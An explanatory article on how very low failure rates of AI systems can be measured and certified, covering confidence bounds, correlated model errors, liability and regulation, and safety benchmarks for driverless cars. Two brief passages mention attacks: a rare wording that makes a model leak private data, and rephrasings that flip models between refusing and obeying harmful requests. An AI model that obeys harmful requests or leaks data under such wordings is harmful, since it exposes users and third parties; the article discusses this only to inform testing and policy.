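# Certifying rare failures of AI systems: how very low failure rates can be measured, and who should vouch for them

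## What is a rare failure, and how is its rate stated?

A rare failure of an AI system is an unacceptable outcome that happens so seldom that ordinary testing will probably miss it. Examples are a chatbot that gives a dangerous drug dose once in a million answers and a driverless car that overlooks a pedestrian once in many millions of miles. Certifying a rare failure means producing evidence, strong enough for others to rely on, that it happens no more often than a stated limit. Aircraft engineers, nuclear engineers and drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. The makers of language models (programs such as ChatGPT that answer text with text) and of AI agents (systems that also take actions, such as running software, sending messages or spending money) began working on it recently and have borrowed most of their vocabulary from the older fields.

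### Failures, demands and rates

A *failure* is an outcome that a stated rule, fixed before testing, counts as unacceptable. The rule has to come first because people disagree about what should count, for example when a model declines to answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the question to a human. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of easy questions, counted every refusal as a failure, which lowered the main score of one leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, by 4.4 points. Each rule is sensible for its purpose, but failure rates measured under different rules can't be compared.

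The rule also needs a *grader* to apply it. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, insists on separating the actual failure from the judgement about it. When failures are rare, grading mistakes can outnumber them. If a system fails once in a million answers and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, the tester will collect about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

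A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to act correctly. A single question is a natural demand for a chatbot that answers factual questions, while a demand on a customer-service bot may be a whole billing dispute spread over a dozen messages. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per demand or, for a system that runs continuously, the expected number of failures per hour or per mile.

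A conventional program with a bug fails every time it receives the input that triggers the bug, but its failures can still be described with probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, attribute the randomness of the errors to the inputs, which arrive in an order nobody can predict. Language models add a second source of randomness because they usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next.

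### Nines, scale and units

Engineers abbreviate very high success rates by counting the *nines* in the percentage. Three nines means 99.9% success, or 1,000 failures per million demands. Five nines means 99.999%, or 10 failures per million. Each additional nine changes the success percentage only slightly but cuts the number of failures tenfold.

How much a given failure rate matters depends on how much people use the system. At one failure per million demands, a system that people use a million times a day fails about once a day on average. If each demand fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* demands is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% here. So more than a third of days pass without a failure, and some days have two or three. A single user who asks twenty questions a day would wait 137 years, on average, to see one. Someone who tries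 the system for a week is therefore unlikely to learn anything about this failure, even though the company that runs it has to expect hundreds a year.

A million uses a day is also small by current standards. In July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or 2.6 billion a day. A year later, its maker, OpenAI, had more than a billion active users, BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

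| Success rate | Shorthand | Failures a day at 1 million demands | Failures a day at 2.6 billion demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two nines | 10,000 | 26 million |
| 99.9% | three nines | 1,000 | 2.6 million |
| 99.99% | four nines | 100 | 260,000 |
| 99.999% | five nines | 10 | 26,000 |
| 99.9999% | six nines | 1 | 2,600 |

Most of those 2.6 billion messages could do no serious harm even if the answer were wrong, so the last column is not a count of seriously harmful failures. The same multiplication gives that count if it includes only the messages that could produce such failures.

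A rate also needs a unit. Failures per answer, per hour and per mile are different quantities, and to compare them you need to know how many answers the system gives, or how many miles it covers, in an hour. A car that fails once per million miles fails about once every 33,000 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, and about once every 17,000 hours at 60. An agent that fails once per million commands and issues 200 commands per task fails once every 5,000 tasks.

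Converting a failure limit from a period of time to a single input can change the number by several orders of magnitude. For a system that receives *K* inputs per unit of time and may fail with probability *P* over a period *t*, Butler and Finelli give the permitted failure rate per input as −ln(1 − *P*)/(*Kt*), which for small *P* is almost exactly *P*/(*Kt*). A limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, at ten inputs a second, is therefore about 2.8×10⁻¹⁵ per input. A program that failed once in a trillion inputs would miss that limit by a factor of 360. The formula assumes that every input carries the same risk, which is often false. For example, driving a mile in a snowstorm is riskier than driving a mile in sunshine.

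A count of incidents becomes a rate only when it is divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues counted the times a car left self-driving mode in the records of four companies that tested driverless cars in California between late 2017 and late 2019. Ranking the companies by the number of these events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

### The operational profile and the upper confidence bound

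A system can have different failure rates for different users because they ask different things of it. The *operational profile* is the mix of situations the system meets in real use, with each situation's share of that use. Multiplying each share by the probability of failure in that situation and adding the results gives the failure rate.

Zhao illustrates this with figures from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user would see a failure rate of about 13% if 90% of their questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 41% if the mix were reversed. The model has no single "true" failure rate, so a claim that leaves out the profile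 is incomplete.

For the same reason, counting bugs is a poor way to judge reliability. Zhao recalls an old study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

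Testers can only estimate a system's failure rate from the number of failures they observe in a set of trials. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure is compatible with a true rate of zero, one in a million, or, with some luck, one in a thousand. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

The study *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* was designed to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. The researchers calculated that if none of them developed liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. At a rate of exactly 2.4 per 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,250 patients is (1 − 0.0024)¹²⁵⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The figure of 2.4 per 1,000 is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so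 the true rate could be zero. The bound reflects how few patients the study covers as much as how safe the drug is.

### What an average score hides

Most published scores for AI models are averages that give the share of questions a model answered correctly, often with one try per question. Near the top of the scale, models with almost the same score can have substantially different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on variants of one school maths problem, two models that both exceeded 99.9% differed 2.4-fold in failures (254 against 614 per million).

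A single try per question also reveals little about consistency, which Kelly and colleagues set out to measure. Their exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The questions are meant to be easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of a family's four versions four times. The same five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

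Under this harsh scoring, a model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries earns only a third of the credit, because only five of the fifteen ways to pick four tries from the six leave out the wrong answer. Part of the drop occurs simply because a model has more chances to go wrong when it must answer sixteen times.

The arithmetic explains only part of the pattern. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of errors had fallen at random, it would have given sixteen answers without an error about 70% of the time, not 92.4%. It did better because its errors cluster on a few questions that it fails almost every time, while it gets the rest right almost every time. Across all eighteen models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. The single-try average doesn't separate these two kinds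 of failure, but the difference matters to users because asking again may fix only the intermittent kind.

The 14% is not a failure rate for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. The exam therefore doesn't reflect an operational profile. The questions are also only relatively easy. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and they didn't have to do so sixteen times. The exam is also far too small to measure rare failures in the sense used here. Even a perfect score on 544 independently drawn questions would give an upper confidence bound of about 5.5 failures per 1,000. When a second AI model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged some as possibly acceptable. These made up about 0.3% of all answers, or 3,000 per million, and grading errors on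 that scale would hide a failure rate of one in a million.

AI agents' average accuracy has improved faster than their consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal from the older models to the newer ones, but a combined measure of reliability rose only a little. That measure covers consistency, tolerance of rewording and technical faults, and whether a model's confidence matches its results. The task sets are small (165 and 26 tasks), and the newest models are missing. GPT-6.2 Astra's steadiness on single questions suggests that consistency may have improved since, but answering one question is much simpler than finishing a task with many steps.

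### Deliberate attack and severity

*Tail reliability* means how seldom a system fails when failures are too rare for ordinary test scores to show. It differs from resistance to attack, though people easily confuse the two. A failure rate depends on an operational profile, which an attacker ignores. Suppose one peculiar wording makes a model reveal private data, and ordinary users would type it once in a billion questions. The wording adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but someone who has discovered it can send it a thousand times in an afternoon. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assign such cases to security, which needs an explicit account of who the attacker is, and Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests.

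Improving a system in one respect also does not reliably improve it in others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes Stanford experiments that tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar images and resistance to tampered ones. Almost every change to the training improved only one measure. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data. These are older systems and the result may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason to test resistance to attack separately.

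A failure rate does not measure how severe the failures are. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations, and they note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A thousand failures per million that cost $10 each add up to $10,000. One failure per million that costs $10 million is a thousand times worse, even though the failure rate is a thousand times lower. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are disasters, or unreliable but safe if it fails often but always harmlessly.

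The practical remedy is to set a minimum severity and state the rate of failures at or above it. Zhao gives the example of a customer-service model. The demand is one conversation about a disputed bill, and the operational profile describes a stated group of customers. A failure counts if it reaches level 3 on a severity scale, which might include disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The operator accepts the model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures is below 2.5%. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would meet that condition, provided that the conversations are independent and match the profile, and that the grader misses no serious failures. Zhao uses 2.5% only as a placeholder. A model that barely met it could have about 25,000 serious failures a day if it handled a million disputes daily.

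## Why does measuring rare failures fall to regulators?

Developers test their own systems, and buyers can try a system before they pay for it, so regulators need a reason to get involved. Supporters of public involvement usually give four: buyers can't see rare failures, the victims are often not the buyers, copies of one model fail together, and developers control the evidence. There is a serious objection to each reason. A rival approach is to make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of requiring certificates.

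### What buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a lemon, but the buyer doesn't. Suppose half the cars are sound, worth $10,000 to their owners and $11,000 to buyers, and half are lemons, worth $4,000 to their owners and $5,000 to buyers. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $8,000. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $5,000 or less. The sound cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid their owners enough if they could tell which cars were sound.

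Buyers of AI systems can't easily tell which model is safer when serious failures are rare. Suppose one customer-service model fails seriously once in 10,000 conversations and another does so once in a million. A company that tries each for 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no serious failure from the worse model and a 99.9% chance with the better one. Most buyers will see no failures from either and choose the cheaper model, so the developer of the safer one can't charge more for failing 100 times less often. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of the subject, makes the general point that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous one. That is enough to give firms the right incentive, but only if customers' knowledge is perfect.

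The market for AI is in one respect worse than Akerlof's market for used cars, where the seller knows what is wrong with the car. An AI developer may not know whether its own model fails once in 10,000 conversations or once in a million, because measuring this is expensive and no customer will pay extra for the result.

Some buyers, however, are large enough to detect rare failures themselves. A bank that holds a million conversations a day would meet about 100 serious failures a day from the worse model, and would soon notice them if it checked. Smaller buyers could choose the same model as the bank, demand a warranty, or pay a private testing firm for ratings. So the argument applies mainly to systems with many small buyers, and to failures that leave no visible trace, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose. Even in those cases, it shows only that buyers need a measurement they can trust,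 which someone other than a public authority might supply.

### Harm to people who did not buy the system

AI failures can harm people who did not choose the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a job applicant screened by an employer's model. Even a buyer who knew the failure rate exactly would have limited reason to pay to protect these people, so better information does not solve this problem.

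Economists usually reply that liability law exists for this purpose. If the car company has to compensate injured pedestrians, their injuries become a cost to the company. This works for the pedestrian, who knows about the collision and can identify the car, but much less well for the applicant, who probably never learns that a model made a mistake.

### Shared faults

Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a bookkeeper who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, the firms together average one a day, and have more than five on the same day only about once in 1,700 days. Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model instead, and that on one day in a thousand they all receive a new kind of tax form that the model always misreads. The failure rate is the same, still averaging one a day across the firms, but typically no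 firm has a failure for 999 days and then all 1,000 fail on the same day.

Researchers call this dependence on a common model *algorithmic monoculture*. Copies of a chatbot share the errors that the model makes on every try, which caused about half of the shortfall in Google's exam. But a chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so its intermittent errors affect different users at different times. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, therefore goes too far for chatbots when it says that the errors of institutions that share a model become perfectly correlated.

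A shared fault also makes it harder to get around a wrong decision. Someone turned down by one bank can normally apply to another, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that this helps far less when the banks' errors are correlated.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with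 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Part of that difference may come from applicants who suited the job badly rather than from model errors.

Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-interception program. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

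Taking the majority's answer from groups of three programs still cut average failures from 387 per million to 131, but the average would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all five.

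These test results do not show how often a shared fault harms many users at once in real life. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a developer that finds the fault can repair every copy with one update, whereas 1,000 bookkeepers would each have to learn from their own mistakes. But the update can't undo the harm done on the day all the copies failed. Each buyer also chooses a model without considering how many others depend on it. A public authority could track how many do, and this is a better argument for involving one than the need to measure the failure rate, which any competent tester could do.

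### Who holds the evidence

The developer has the test results, usage logs and complaints, and usually also decides what counts as a failure, which grader to use and what to publish. Each choice can improve the result without anybody lying. Counting refusals as failures, for example, can shift a model's score by several points. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In some cases the effect was especially large for models from the same company.

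European law now requires AI providers to share some of this knowledge. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI law, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a "high-risk" one can ask the original provider for technical documents, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty covers only failures the provider knows about, so it is little help with rare ones that no one has looked for.

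The developer's knowledge can also be an argument for leaving the decision with the developer. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that the main advantage of liability is that the people who know most about the risk decide how careful to be. On this view, the law should make the developer pay for accidents and let it choose its own precautions rather than have an outsider dictate them.

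### When liability is enough

Shavell's model shows when that would work. A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that always has to pay for the harm minimises the same sum, so it chooses that level by itself. But victims sue only with some probability *q*, and a company can't pay more than its assets, *y*. The company therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*) and behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is.

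Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and a testing programme would cut its yearly probability from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The programme is worth $5 million a year to society. A company with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would save only $250,000 a year on average, so it would turn down a programme that cost $1 million.

Liability therefore works well for losses that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay. If a delivery robot regularly scratches parked cars, the owners know whom to blame, the company can pay, and it soon learns from the bills how often the robot fails, without needing a certificate. If only some victims sue, courts can compensate by raising damages. When one in ten sues, damages of ten times the harm restore the company's incentive to prevent failures, as long as it can pay them.

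Lawsuits work less well when harm is spread across many people. If a model costs each of a million people $20, no individual has a reason to sue, because the case would cost more than it would recover. Lawsuits also work less well when the harm exceeds what the company owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay higher damages. Shavell observes that even large firms can often do more harm than their assets would cover.

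Rarity alone causes no problem in the basic model, where companies know the probability of an accident. In practice, a company whose system rarely fails may go years without a lawsuit and conclude that the system is safe. Shavell covers this case in an extension of the model, where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and rules can make up for their underestimate. A regulator would have to collect information to be in that position, and incident reports from every developer might be enough.

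Even when a company is insured, somebody still has to measure its failure rate, because any insurer needs an estimate of it. The insurer might even act as the certifier. In Shavell's survey, an insurer that can observe a company's precautions sets the premium at the expected harm, and the company then takes the right amount of care to keep the premium down. An insurer that can't observe them usually offers only partial cover, since full cover would leave the company little reason to be careful. Faults shared by many customers are also a problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

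Courts also make mistakes. Under the usual rule, negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, so a court must decide how much care would have been enough. A single accident gives the court almost no evidence of whether a system fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable verdicts discourage useful business, and that safety standards set in advance can reduce the risk of litigation. In their view, complying with the standards should protect a company from lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

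### What a regulator can get wrong

A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's 1983 model, the best it can do is require the precautions that suit the average risk, which is too much for safer companies and too little for more dangerous ones. Shavell's solution is to combine regulation with liability, unless liability is either fully effective or very weak. The standard is then a minimum that can be lower than under regulation alone, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to take more precautions than it requires. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, suggests that existing practice broadly follows this logic, since serious hazards to health and the environment are heavily regulated while ordinary accidents are mainly left to lawsuits.

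The model assumes that the regulator can measure compliance, but an AI regulator may lack the skill to do so, and it might also write a bad measure into law. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes in phrasing made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A certificate based on one fixed set of questions could miss this. CSET concludes from the Stanford image-recognition experiments that a single technical specification or test for reliability would be a mistake, because improving the measured quality may not improve the others. If the law rewarded one score, developers would have little reason to work on anything else.

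This is a stronger argument against a fixed test than against a required failure rate, since a regulator could set the rate and let testers change their questions. But it does mean a weak regulator could do harm by certifying a failure rate that buyers would otherwise have doubted.

### What the law asks for today

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, companies must reduce the risks of such a system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". They must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". This comes close to requiring a failure rate, since the company must set a threshold before testing. But the article doesn't specify the threshold or how much confidence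 the test must provide.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", again without a number. Companies must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but an accuracy score can hide rare failures. The Commission itself must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In a legal analysis of the article, Finck and co-authors (2025) found shortcomings that they hoped technical standards would help fix.

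Those standards are late, which the Digital Omnibus gives as one reason complying with the Act has been harder than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to the other.

In the United States the main reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSET quotes the framework's definitions of reliability, which means doing what is required over a set period and in set conditions without failing, and robustness, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". An engineer could turn both into numbers by specifying the requirement, the interval and the circumstances, but the framework leaves those choices to its users.

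Levy and Perl, who also examined China's rules and the Council of Europe's AI convention, found no major framework that sets a numerical level of acceptable risk or specifies a technical method for checking it. They add, citing the legal scholar Martin Ebers, that companies under the EU Act largely certify themselves. So one company could test its hiring system against a limit of one wrongful rejection in a hundred and a competitor against one in a million, and the wording of Articles 9 and 15 doesn't determine which threshold is "appropriate".

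## How low should the failure rate be, and who decides?

Even if a test shows that a hiring system wrongly rejects at most one applicant in 10,000, someone must still decide whether that rate is low enough. The answer depends on how much a wrongful rejection matters, what the system is worth to everyone else, and how employers would choose without it. The *required failure rate*, often written δ, is the highest rate that a regulator will accept for a given use, and choosing it is a value judgement. Levy and Perl, whose certification scheme starts with a public authority fixing δ, call this step "a normative act". The rate can't be set at zero, because no finite test can demonstrate that a system never fails.

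### Fixed numbers

The best-known limit is one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹), which aircraft makers use for failures that could destroy an airliner. According to the US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), the number comes from British officials who certified the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s to be about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should do better, causing fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷). Checking the total would have meant analysing every hazard together, so the officials instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹.

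The limit was originally based on a comparison with the aircraft of the day, and the hundred kinds of failure were assumed rather than counted. The limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one particular kind of catastrophic failure every 333 years on average. If all hundred kinds occurred at exactly the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophic failure about every three years.

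Milder failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA does not treat these figures as goals for the accident rate, and meeting them is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A maker also cannot rely on its calculation if experience shows that the failure happens. A regulator that borrowed only the 10⁻⁹ figure for AI would leave out the ban on single failures, which the Concorde standard put above any number.

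*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure limits for the four "safety integrity levels" in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A system that acts only when needed, such as one that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, must fail on fewer than one demand in ten at level 1. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the limit at level 4 is one in 10,000. For systems that run continuously, the limit goes from 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

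The limits per demand and per hour roughly agree for a system that has to act once a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, but they don't agree for a chatbot that handles a million demands a day. Even the strictest level's limit of one failure in 10,000 demands would allow it 100 failures a day. Somebody also has to decide which level a given system needs. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard attaches a failure rate to a safety function but recommends methods of writing the software rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves that rate. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the rate to an assessor.

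### Comparison with people

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, driverless cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with these cars than without them. A UN regulation on automated driving, still a draft in June 2026, uses nearly the same wording.

The law could have used a different driver as the benchmark for driverless cars. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, put forward three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the car would have to beat. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone the Commissions consulted agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but "thereafter opinions divided".

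The choice of benchmark matters a lot because a minority of bad drivers raises the average crash rate. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 each cause one crash per million miles, and the other ten, who drink or look at their phones, each cause 11. The average is two crashes per million miles and the median is one. A car that causes 1.8 is 10% safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine drivers out of ten. A sober and attentive driver is an even stricter benchmark than the median, since ordinary drivers are sometimes tired.

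The UK government argues that "careful and competent" is already a stricter standard than the average driver. It proposes to judge cars by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards and treat other road users, rather than by a crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for cars that keep themselves in lane, and defines the benchmark as a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a standard is easy to explain to the public, and people in the UK government's workshops described good driving in the same terms.

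A driving test is a weak way to limit rare failures. An examiner who watches a self-driving car for a few hundred miles will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million miles. Driving tests work for people partly because the examiner can assume a lot about them, for example that someone who stops for one pedestrian will also recognise one in a costume.

Comparing a driverless car's crash rate with the average driver's can mislead. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new driverless car, full of safety equipment, on empty city streets in good weather. The average driver has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives through snow at dusk. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile about fivefold. Automatic emergency braking could also account for all of the new car's advantage,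 even if the computer driver made the car slightly less safe.

Even choosing which human to compare a chatbot with is hard. Someone who asks about a drug dose at three in the morning may have no pharmacist to ask, and without the chatbot would realistically have to guess.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Another approach is to require that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", without setting a number in advance. A company has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

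Suppose an extra check costs $1 million a year and cuts a system's failures from two per million demands to one, and each failure does $50,000 of harm. At 100,000 demands a year, the check prevents one failure a decade, or $5,000 of harm a year on average, so the company may skip it. At a million demands a day, it prevents 365 failures a year, or about $18 million of harm, so the company has to install it. The required failure rate therefore falls as use grows, unlike a fixed limit per demand. This makes the principle attractive for AI models, whose use can grow a thousandfold without any change to the product.

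The principle still depends on measurement. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to combine the failure rates of parts. In the example, an accident happens if a program and a mechanical device both fail, or if a third part fails. The mechanical device has a failure rate of one in 100 and the third part one in 100,000. Engineers commonly enter an absurdly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, and so put all their effort into the third part. If the evidence supports a rate of only one in 100 for the program, the program and the device fail together once in 10,000 (assuming independence). That is ten times as often as the third part fails, so the engineers have been improving the wrong component.

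The principle also needs an upper limit on risk. Without one, a company could keep selling a very dangerous system on the grounds that making it safer would be too expensive.

### The cost of waiting

A strict limit can lead to more deaths if it keeps a product off the market that is safer than what people use now. To estimate how many, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, compared a policy that admits driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios, which varied how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, how much people drove and other factors. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives in the long run in every scenario,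 and in the short run in most of them.

In one example, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of all miles in the United States after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, the law bars the cars from sale until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, so the cars cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

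Very little of the difference comes from the early, mediocre cars. If the cars' share of traffic grew steadily, more than nine-tenths of the 1.1 million would be people saved after 2035, when the cars were already about 90% safer. The case for early release is that the cars would spread sooner and, by learning from the miles they drive, improve sooner. If developers could train them nearly as well with simulators and small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths than the example suggests.

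Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because public anger after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work. RAND also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached either threshold, which is a serious gap in a policy that depends on recognising a 10% improvement.

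Koopman and Widen object that the policy may put today's road users at extra risk to benefit future ones. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author who finds it odd that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. That comparison is a bit unfair, since a trial is judged by whether patients on the drug do worse than the other patients. But pedestrians, unlike trial patients, did not agree to take part.

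The argument also depends on the activity already killing many people, as driving does. Delaying a chatbot for billing disputes by a year would cost its owner money but probably wouldn't cause any deaths.

### Fewer deaths, but different people

Suppose driverless cars would kill 1,000 fewer passengers a year than human drivers do, but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman and Widen take this case from the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought such cars might be unacceptable even though they would save 900 lives a year overall.

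A fixed limit on deaths per mile or a comparison with the average driver would let this car through if the total was low enough. RAND's reasoning would favour releasing it quickly. The "careful and competent" standard would stop it if the pedestrians died because the car ran red lights, but perhaps not if the car otherwise drove impeccably but noticed people in dark clothes half a second too late. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the maker would have to prevent the 100 deaths if it could do so at a reasonable cost; otherwise the car would pass.

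A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission took the strict view that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Koopman defends a version of this view in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. He imagines an extreme case in which American road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all of the 10,000 are children on marked crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He concludes that a car should have to meet several limits at once, including no "substantive increase" in risk to any identifiable group, and that a good result on one shouldn't make up for failing another.

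I think he is right about the children, but by Goodall's figures, if a regulator applies the rule and blocks that car, 900 more people die each year. The rule also depends on how finely one divides the population, because with enough categories some group will always fare worse, if only by chance. A workable version would set separate limits for a few large groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and make the regulator justify any exception in public.

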